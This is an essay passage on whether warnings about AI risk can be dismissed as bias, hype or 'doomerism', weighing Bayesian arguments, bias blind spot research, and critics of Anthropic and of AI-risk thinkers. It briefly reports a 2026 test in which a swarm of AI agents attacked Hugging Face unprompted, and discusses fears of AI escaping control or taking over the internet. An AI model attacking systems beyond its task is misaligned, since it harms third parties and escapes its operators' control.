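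*Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) tests an extreme case, the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler favored it. This argument can be reasonable in Bayesian terms. If Hitler approved of bad policies more often than good ones, he was the kind of source mentioned in the previous section, whose endorsement counts against a claim.

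In three experiments, people's opinion of the argument varied with the probabilities that ought to matter. In the first two, the researchers used probabilities the participants had stated to calculate how convincing each participant should find the argument. In the third, they supplied the frequencies. The participants' ratings matched the calculations well, though the researchers had no adjustable numbers to improve the fit. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem and a Bayesian congruent prior* describes a related experiment on how far such attacks change people's beliefs. In that experiment too, people were very sensitive to whether a piece of evidence bore on the truth of the claim.

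These results suggest that people reason consistently from their estimates, but they don't show whether the estimates are accurate. In the first two experiments by Harris and colleagues, a participant who greatly overestimated how often Hitler favored bad policies would still have matched the researchers' calculation, because it started from the participant's own estimate. Likewise, someone convinced that nearly everyone worried about AI just wants attention will be consistent in giving their warnings almost no weight, even if they have no good evidence for that belief.

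### What it takes to show that someone is biased

The calculation about the expert assumed a 50 percent chance that she would warn regardless. In a real dispute, someone has to justify that number, or at least justify thinking it is well above zero. Ballantyne regards this as the hard part of debunking. Once we have good reason to think a person is biased about a question, it is easy to conclude that we should trust her word on it less. He examines four ways of finding such a reason.

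The quickest way to conclude that an opponent is biased is to argue from one's own opinion. If I have reasons to think I am right, then anyone who disagrees is wrong, and if they have the same evidence, are as clever as I am and haven't made a mere slip, they must be biased. Ballantyne calls this the Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy and rejects it because it would let us dismiss anyone who disagreed with us, including people we know to be better judges than ourselves.

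Sometimes, though, the evidence against a view is overwhelming. Ballantyne borrows the case of the Flat Earth Society from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Some of its members are very clever, seem sincere, and know about the photographs from space. If they still think the earth is flat, something has gone wrong in their thinking, and bias is a reasonable explanation. But few serious disputes are like this, and in the one over AI risk, neither side has evidence as conclusive as those photographs.

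A more widely useful method is to find a factor that tends to distort judgments of a certain kind and show that it applies to the person. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a contest for high-school musicians and are sure Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is right, because you wouldn't trust any parent to judge a contest their own child is in.

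Ballantyne adds that the father might also be a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favoring his own students. That training may cancel out the effect of being a father, in which case you have no good reason to call him biased. So an accuser must also have looked properly for anything that would counteract the bias. People seldom do, because they already expect those who disagree with them to be biased. Someone who learns that a charity devoted to AI risk pays a safety researcher's salary should also check whether she has published results the charity would have disliked. The accuser also needs to check himself for similar sources of bias. If your own child was playing too, you have as much reason to distrust yourself as to distrust Aksel's father.

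The remaining strategy is to reason that one of us is biased and it isn't me, so it must be you. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has defended something close to this. He admitted that he risked "sounding like a bit of a jerk", but wrote that he thinks he has more self-knowledge than a great many academics he knows, which lets him discount their disagreement to some extent.

Ballantyne answers with the case of a pilot, adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga. Earhart is flying a small plane above 10,000 feet, where pilots often suffer from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment without the pilot noticing. She calculates how much fuel she has left, and the calculation looks right. But it would also look right if she were hypoxic, so checking it again won't help. She needs an oxygen detector. Ballantyne also describes a real case, in which the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his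 collaborators shut themselves in a steel chamber and pumped out air. Onlookers saw that two of them had turned blue and could barely stand, so they let the pressure rise. The notes from inside the chamber include an indignant complaint that "some bastard has turned tap".

Drawing on research into the bias blind spot, Ballantyne argues that we are in the pilot's position whenever we look into our own minds, find no bias, and conclude that the other person must be biased.

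### How strong the evidence for a blind spot is

The term "bias blind spot" comes from Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*. They first asked 24 students in a Stanford psychology course to read descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used the words "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. They rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75, with a gap on all eight biases.

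Students at an elite university may really be less biased than the average American, so the next year Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students in the same course to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with students rating themselves at 5.05 and the average classmate at 5.85, and only four of the eight differences were statistically significant individually. A survey of 76 travelers waiting for flights at San Francisco airport gave similar results.

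The second survey also asked about three failings that people can hardly avoid noticing in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long projects take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these (5.68 against 5.05), although the difference could be due to chance. If the students had only been flattering themselves, they should have rated themselves better on these failings too. Pronin and colleagues concluded that people also fail to see biases in themselves that operate unconsciously.

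In another study, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how this tendency might have affected them, and still insisted that their ratings were accurate. In the last study, participants and a peer each took a test of social intelligence and then rated how valid it was. Those who did well tended to rate it as more valid than those who did badly. Participants recognized this self-serving pattern in the peer's rating but not in their own.

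Pronin (2007) named two main causes of the blind spot besides the wish to think well of oneself. People judge their own bias by introspection, although most biases work unconsciously. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently must be biased. Ballantyne describes an experiment that illustrates the second cause. American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who supported it did. Some of the opponents may have been right, but judging by these findings, people will suspect bias in whoever disagrees with them, whether or not it is there.

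Later studies have repeatedly found the same gap between how people rate themselves and others, but its causes are less certain. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments on 18 biases with 1,057 people in the United States and Canada. Participants rated themselves less prone to every bias than the average respondent. In the first experiment, their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were 4.20 for themselves and 4.73 for others.

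The researchers first tested whether people with a large blind spot really are less biased than others, as they believe. People who scored higher on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots, but greater resistance to the biases did not explain this. Introspection also explained little, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation in people's blind spots. Participants said that even when they judged themselves, they relied more on how people generally behave than on looking inward.

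Mandel and colleagues found most support for a more mundane explanation. Participants in these surveys read that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people, then rate how strongly the average person shows it. They can sensibly repeat what they have just read, but they have not read that they themselves show the tendency, so they are freer in rating themselves. As this explanation predicts, self-ratings varied more than ratings of others. In the first experiment, 74 percent of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, while only 50 percent rated themselves that high. The explanation also fits a result from the first Stanford survey, in which students rated one of their parents about as biased as themselves.

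If this is right, the surveys exaggerate how blind people are to their own bias. The conversational explanation works less well, though, for the students' opinions of the president, or for the study with the peer's test, where participants judged ratings that they and another person had just made. The surveys also can't show which of the two ratings was wrong. When a class gives itself 5.05 and its average member 5.85, the ratings can't all be accurate, but the students may have been too kind to themselves or too hard on each other. For Ballantyne's purposes either mistake is damaging, because a debunker has to judge both parties correctly. His warning therefore holds in a weaker form. Failing to find a bias in oneself is poor evidence that none is there, but the surveys don't show that everyone who thinks an opponent more biased than himself is mistaken.

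Ballantyne concludes that we can debunk our opponents less often than we would like and should hold our controversial opinions with less confidence. In the example of the expert, if you can't show that she is biased, you have to treat her warning as having a likelihood ratio near 4 rather than near 1, even if you would prefer to ignore it. He doubts that people can fix the problem by trying harder to be fair. A standard technique is to argue against one's own first judgment, but people who struggle to think of counterarguments sometimes end up more convinced that they were right. He prefers something like recusal, in which a journal editor or dean with a possible bias lets someone else decide, though he is unsure how it would work for opinions.

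### When it is worth mentioning a bias

The same example shows why three of the conditions for a fair accusation in Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay, described earlier, make sense: surprise, a number and a less biased alternative.

Surprise matters because listeners usually allow for obvious biases before anyone mentions them. If you already knew that the expert's institute depends on public alarm, you took that into account when you gave her warning a ratio of about 1.5. If a critic then reminds you who employs her, lowering the ratio again would mistakenly count the same bias twice. But you would have reason to lower it if the critic revealed that the institute had to approve her findings before she could publish them, and you hadn't known that. The new information makes it more likely that she would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real.

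Alexander says it would be fair to mention that 90 percent of social scientists were registered Democrats, if that were so, because such a number is more useful than each side naming a bias for the other to answer. To adjust our confidence, we would still need to know how much more often Democrats reach a certain conclusion when it is false, and party registration only hints at that. But a rough measure of how common a possible bias is, and which way it leans, is better than a story about motives.

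Alexander himself raises a difficulty with looking for less biased sources: the people with the most at stake often know the most. When a plumber and a teacher argue about cutting teachers' pay, the teacher has more to gain but also knows more about teaching. Likelihood ratios can account for both bias and knowledge. Suppose an insider has a 50 percent chance of warning whether or not the danger is real, and otherwise judges correctly 95 percent of the time. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.975/0.525, or about 1.9. A warning from an impartial outsider who is right only 60 percent of the time has a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the insider is the better guide despite her bias.

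An accusation of bias is most useful when the listener can turn to another source that is impartial and well informed. Alexander says he can act on a warning to distrust drug companies' studies in favor of independent laboratories' studies, but a warning to distrust economists because they all favor capitalism leaves him with nobody to ask. Both situations arise with AI. A reader who doubts a company's safety tests can look for tests that outsiders ran. But a reader who doubts everyone's p(doom), because each expert has a career, reputation or circle of friends tied to the answer, has no impartial experts to turn to and has to compare the experts' biases.

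## Hype: the charge that AI is talked up for gain

The people who build AI can earn enormous sums from it, so critics often dismiss what they say, including their warnings, as hype. The critics may mean that companies exaggerate what their products can do in order to raise money, that warnings of catastrophe are a way to advertise products as powerful, or that the warnings are a bid for regulation that would shut out rivals. These charges need different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

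### Exaggeration, advertising and regulatory capture

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts a promoter's account of what a technology can do but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* repeats an example of exaggeration from the writer Cory Doctorow, who says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning the claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns the public about the ray helps Zuckerberg sell it.

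Vinsel was complaining about critics more than companies. The critics he described spread the hype unintentionally and need not profit from it. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* turns his idea into the charge that the warnings are advertising, remarking that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". On this view, a machine that could destroy the world must also be worth a lot of money.

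The third charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applies an old story about Prohibition to AI. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because they could then sell illegal liquor. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers, as SiliconANGLE (2023) explains, exploit the alarm, such as executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he has a financial interest in opposing such regulation.

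David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that his company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

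Only the charge of exaggeration bears directly on how dangerous AI is. If AI is much weaker than companies claim, it is probably also less dangerous than they claim. The other two charges are about why people give warnings. Someone using warnings to advertise a product has to persuade customers that the company can control it, while someone using them to seek regulation has to persuade lawmakers that the industry can't be left to itself.

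In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, and supported this by saying that its model Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. A lawmaker could take that figure as a warning and an investor could take it as a sales pitch, but both would be relying on the company's word.

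### The advertising charge, premise by premise

Written out, the advertising charge has three premises:

1. Warnings of catastrophe raise the value of AI companies.
2. The people who give the warnings profit from this.
3. The profit explains why they give them.

If all three were true, the warnings would be poor evidence of danger, though the danger might still be real.

Anthropic seems to be the best case for the first premise. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive called for slower AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 19 November the company went public and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News (2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17 percent above their offering price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But Anthropic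 had taken in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Investors would pay a lot for that growth even if Amodei had never mentioned danger, and there is no otherwise identical company with an optimistic chief executive to compare.

A smaller episode is more informative. On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) connects the fall with a passage in which he said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had made this faster. Investors apparently responded to a claim about Claude's capabilities in an essay about risk. This supports the idea that claims about capability move markets, but doesn't show that talk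 of catastrophe adds to the effect.

Warnings can also cost a company money. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A company that has publicly described such dangers will find it harder to claim it didn't know about them. Some of Amodei's warnings would also be poor advertising. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he named AI companies themselves as a source of risk, and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward to say as the CEO of an AI company".

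The second premise is true of Amodei. He and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic, and *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) values their stakes at nearly $150 billion at the offering price. But it is false of many others who give the same warning. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which is critical of recent predictions of doom, traces their reasoning to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, half a century before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, wants an indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI (the most capable models), which is unlikely to benefit the companies' shareholders.

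Some people have also given up a stake in order to speak. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk freely about the risks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) replies that AI alarm has become "a route to celebrity and political influence". That may be true, but it is a different charge from the one about company valuations, and it could be made against anyone who attracts an audience. The same article mentions that Coxon withdrew from a planned appearance with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, which a man seeking celebrity would be unlikely to do.

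If profit explained the warnings, people with similar stakes would give similar warnings, but they don't. Zuckerberg has a great deal of money in AI, yet he opposes an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei also points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. The Blaze notes that in 2019, when he was research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam, and that GPT-2 now looks primitive. If that was a false alarm, it is a reason to question his judgment, but it points more to a long-standing tendency to worry early than to a plan to sell shares in 2026.

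A simpler explanation than hype is that the same belief could lead some people both to sell AI and to warn about it. Anyone convinced that AI will become extremely powerful has a reason to found an AI company and a reason to be frightened. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges from long experience of "corporate BS" that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but calls the company hypocritical, because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it keeps building AI. Even if a company's warnings are sincere, profit might well influence which ones it publicizes.

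### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics who put present harms first add that talk of extinction, whatever its motive, helps AI companies by drawing attention away from what the companies are doing now. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such talk draws the public's attention away from present harms.

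Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about existential risks from AI, immediate risks such as biased decisions and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

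Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, the closest any result came to showing that the headlines distracted people from those harms. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

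Reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least right after they read five headlines. But people can rate both problems highly, while a legislature with limited time or a foundation with a limited budget may have to choose between them. The critics are partly worried about those choices, which the experiments did not measure.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier* and its critics

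The September essay drew all three charges. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

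He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that AI companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting such evaluators. He said limiting the pace of progress did not mean halting it, and noted that his company's earlier calls for regulation had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

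The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In answer, the newspaper cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found reactions ranging from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the complaint that pacing was nowhere near enough.

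Amodei's own words give the capture charge some support. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the leading companies all slow down together, they keep their lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules would also burden new companies more than rich ones. But Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. That would exempt small start-ups but not one that grew enough to threaten Anthropic, so the effect on competition depends largely on which companies lawmakers count as frontier.

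Regulatory capture does not fully explain the companies' lobbying. In 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, whereas Anthropic obtained amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If OpenAI wanted regulation to keep out rivals, it passed up good opportunities to get it. Anthropic's conduct fits Sacks's description better, since it has supported state regulation and Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block it. Sacks is right that the company wants regulation, but people who believe their own warnings would want it too.

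The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* made nearly the opposite accusation in September, that the proposals might be meant to pre-empt government regulation by letting the industry oversee itself. The November sequel counts against this, since in it Amodei asked for mandatory testing, powers to block the training of dangerous models, and a federal law that lets states go further and keeps companies liable for harm they cause through negligence.

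Other critics looked at who would oversee AI. David Strom, in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), claims that the regulation would rely on institutions tied to Anthropic's founders, investors and friends. The American Conservative makes a similar allegation about the funding of METR, which tests AI models and which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. People can investigate such ties, and if they exist, governments should choose other evaluators. But the ties would not affect whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

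### What the warnings cost

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic went public, Amodei pledged that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". An executive could say that whether or not he meant it. Acts that lose money are better evidence of sincerity, for the same reason that testimony against the speaker's own interest is credible.

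OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after its own security incidents, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the run restarted on 28 August. The company probably lost something by pausing, but any company whose software had just attacked another firm would have reason to stop and look for the fault. The pause is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders fear extinction or hoped to advertise their product.

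Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as hype. In the November sequel, Amodei said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted this, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, began moving more than a hundred others, and barred new frontier models from research on their successors for 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Amodei announced these steps eleven days after the shares began trading, so he can't have meant the announcement to raise the offering price.

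Meanwhile, competitors kept releasing models. Google put out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of what followed. It quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Such an act could raise your estimate a good deal. In the previous section, a warning from an expert with a 50 percent chance of bias raised it from 10 percent to about 14. Suppose the warning comes instead from an executive who is equally likely to be sincere or a profiteer who warns whatever the evidence. After warning, a sincere executive would delay his next model with probability 0.5, and a profiteer with probability 0.1. The warning and the delay together have a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which raises your estimate from 10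 percent to about 22. But if the delay suited the business, so that a profiteer was as likely to order it as a sincere executive, your estimate should stay at about 14.

Critics can reasonably argue that the delay's net cost to Anthropic was small. Amodei writes that responsible practices help the company recruit and sometimes win customers, which is part of his theory of how good behavior spreads through the industry. If so, the company recovers some of what the delay costs. Diario TI adds that he presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

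In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi, who is more worried about AI than Dario Amodei is, examines Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He concludes that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. He praises the commitment to outside evaluators but says that AI companies have not given them the same full access as employees, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic has said that it will postpone training again if its security and alignment are not good enough in January. A second postponement would be stronger evidence of sincerity than the first, because the company would lose more ground to its rivals.

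## Doomerism: the charge that fear of AI comes from temperament, culture or group pressure

Many people who warn about AI have no financial stake in it, so critics who want to explain their fear need a cause other than profit. Some blame religious habits of thought that persist after religious belief has faded. Others blame a dread of change, the vanity of clever people or the pressures of a small community. Critics call this fear "doomerism". Any of these causes weakens a warning only if it would make people expect catastrophe whether or not the danger were real. Critics can't prove this just by showing that the fear has a long history or follows a familiar pattern.

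### Inherited religious patterns

The religious explanation draws on the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) names three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers are frustrated by the limits of bodily life. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) quotes Geraci's description of the "fantastic paradise" that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil imagine.

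Moravec and Kurzweil, whom Geraci writes about, look forward to AI, but Thelot extends the pattern to people who fear it. In the same essay, which the Social Science Research Council published, Thelot calls the superintelligence of the "doomer scenario" a "quasi-magical entity" and then lists dates on which people expected the apocalypse. But the faithful are saved in the religious version, so the pattern only partly fits Yudkowsky's forecast, in which everyone dies, including those who saw it coming. It better fits people who expect something like paradise if AI goes well and extinction if it doesn't.

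To discredit the fear by its religious origin, a critic would have to show that people whose thinking follows the religious pattern accept arguments for catastrophe that equally knowledgeable people without it reject. Comparing countries might help test this. ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI* is an extract from a later book in which Geraci compares India with the United States. He traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology and the apocalyptic thinking of medieval Europe. This history would help explain why Indian engineers gave much lower p(doom) figures than American engineers with the same training, if they did, but it doesn't show that such a gap exists.

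The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a broader cultural explanation. In 2023, as Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) recounts, they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for an overlapping bundle of futurist beliefs:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves.
- Extropianism and cosmism look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
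- Singularitarianism is the expectation that humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalism is the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes a paper she co-wrote. The paper argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the movement behind it uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Part of the evidence is historical and comes from secondary literature on eugenics and transhumanism, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

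This is mainly a theory of why people want to build AGI. Torres applies it to those who fear AGI by arguing that both groups have the same intellectual origins. Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* notes that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList". Torres told Religion News Service that the two camps are like a quarreling family whose members "share most everything else". But if Andreessen and Yudkowsky share these beliefs, the beliefs can explain at most why both men think AI is so important, not why Andreessen expects abundance and Yudkowsky expects extinction.

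Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label is useful for pointing out assumptions that Silicon Valley's factions share. An outsider can notice these, just as a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one belief in the bundle holds them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, since someone who thinks AI may kill everyone in thirty years will worry about it under almost any philosophy. Brennan adds that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. It seems that people can want to stop AI without holding any of the beliefs in the acronym.

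Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the eugenicists, dismissing AI risk because of where the idea came from would be an example of the genetic fallacy. The history is a reason to check whether AI systems treat disabled people or minorities unfairly, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can keep control of a machine that is cleverer than they are.

### Fear of a changed future

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that fear of AI is mostly a much more common fear of the future. Most people, he says, are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually comfort themselves by thinking it is all science fiction. Hanson thinks ChatGPT made this harder by giving a great many people a glimpse of a distant future at once, and that they called for regulation because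 they were scared. He bases this on four decades among futurists and their audiences and offers no survey or experiment.

He also argues that our descendants would alarm us even if nobody built AI, on three assumptions:

1. Human culture is very malleable.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.

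If so, people with values very unlike ours will soon exist, perhaps while some of us are still alive, and they will be more powerful than us. They will be as "unaligned" as the AI that people fear. Hanson asks why it should matter so much whether our successors are made of metal or flesh. He complains that people who fear the machines more can't say much about why.

Readers can assess this argument without explaining anyone's emotions, and some of Hanson's readers did. One pointed out that he had not highlighted an important difference between the two futures, that all humans die in one of them. Hanson does note other differences, including that the usual AI scenario involves much faster change and that a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. In his default future, older people might retire on their investments, though he admits this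 isn't guaranteed. A reader who accepts the comparison could also conclude that both futures are worth worrying about.

If a general fear of change explains the fear of AI, people who fear AI should dislike other new technology too. Hanson mentions the public's rejection of nuclear power and human genetic engineering, and he may be right about much of the public. His explanation is weaker for the people who developed the arguments for AI risk. Another reader replied that he and his friends, like Yudkowsky, very much welcome new technologies in general. One comment is weak evidence, but Gebru and Torres also describe these people as longing for a transformed world. Both diagnoses could be true, of different people or of one person who longs for some futures and dreads others, but a critic can't attribute the same person's p(doom) to both a general hatred of change and a craving for it.

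In a follow-up essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson adds prejudice against "metal" minds to the causes of AI fear, and says that ignorance of what future AIs will be like inflames the fear of change. Such ignorance is an equally bad basis for a p(doom) of 95 percent and one of 0.1 percent.

### An idea that appeals to clever people

Maciej Cegłowski, who runs a bookmarking website, thinks some people reason themselves into fear because they are clever. His talk *Superintelligence* (2016), given in Zagreb that October, sets out six premises behind Nick Bostrom's case that a machine could rapidly improve itself and escape human control, then raises eleven objections. One is that a great advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a cat carrier. Cegłowski argues against the claim before explaining why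 people believe it, as C. S. Lewis asked critics to do.

Cegłowski's explanation begins with visitors in funny robes who come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. They talk for an hour and you can't find a flaw in their case. On what he calls the inside view, you should believe them, but on the outside view you should notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult. He describes himself as incredibly persuadable, since late-night radio shows about UFOs used to terrify him on the drive home. He thinks people like him should not treat being persuaded as a sign that something is true.

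He is right that a convincing argument can be weak evidence. Suppose that one in a thousand strange and urgent claims is true, and that clever advocates can make a seemingly flawless case for every true one and for one in twenty of the false ones. A claim backed by such a case then has only about a 2 percent chance of being true. But the result depends heavily on how often past predictions of doom came true and on which of them resemble this one. If AI catastrophe belongs with warnings that leading scientists have given about their own field, and one in twenty of those is true, the chance rises to about 51 percent.

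Cegłowski also suggests why this idea in particular would attract clever people. It lets atheists "rationalize their way into the comforts of faith", and he counts four ways a superintelligence is supposed to offer immortality. The idea also casts programmers as heroes on whom the universe depends. Among enthusiasts, he says, people earn more credibility by having more outlandish ideas. These temptations are plausible, but he doesn't show that the people who feel them most are the quickest to believe. Clever people are also more likely to accept an unusual argument if it is sound, so their agreement isn't suspicious in itself.

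His best reason for distrusting them is that AI risk, like string theory, was fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment with the technology of 2016. When experiments can't correct a long chain of abstract reasoning, being good at reasoning may only make the chain longer. AI risk is easier to study by experiment now. Developers can test how models behave when their instructions conflict, and they can study incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. This evidence lets people check some of the premises without trusting anyone's cleverness, though it doesn't settle what a superintelligence would do.

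### Resemblance and origin

Cegłowski's most quoted comparison is between AI risk and religion. In his account, the imagined machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, and believers feel they must act at once. He adds, "And of course, they need money!" These features describe the style of the belief. A hospital appealing for help during an epidemic also asks for money urgently. To discredit the belief's origin, a critic would have to show that people hold it because it resembles religion and would still hold it if the evidence were much weaker.

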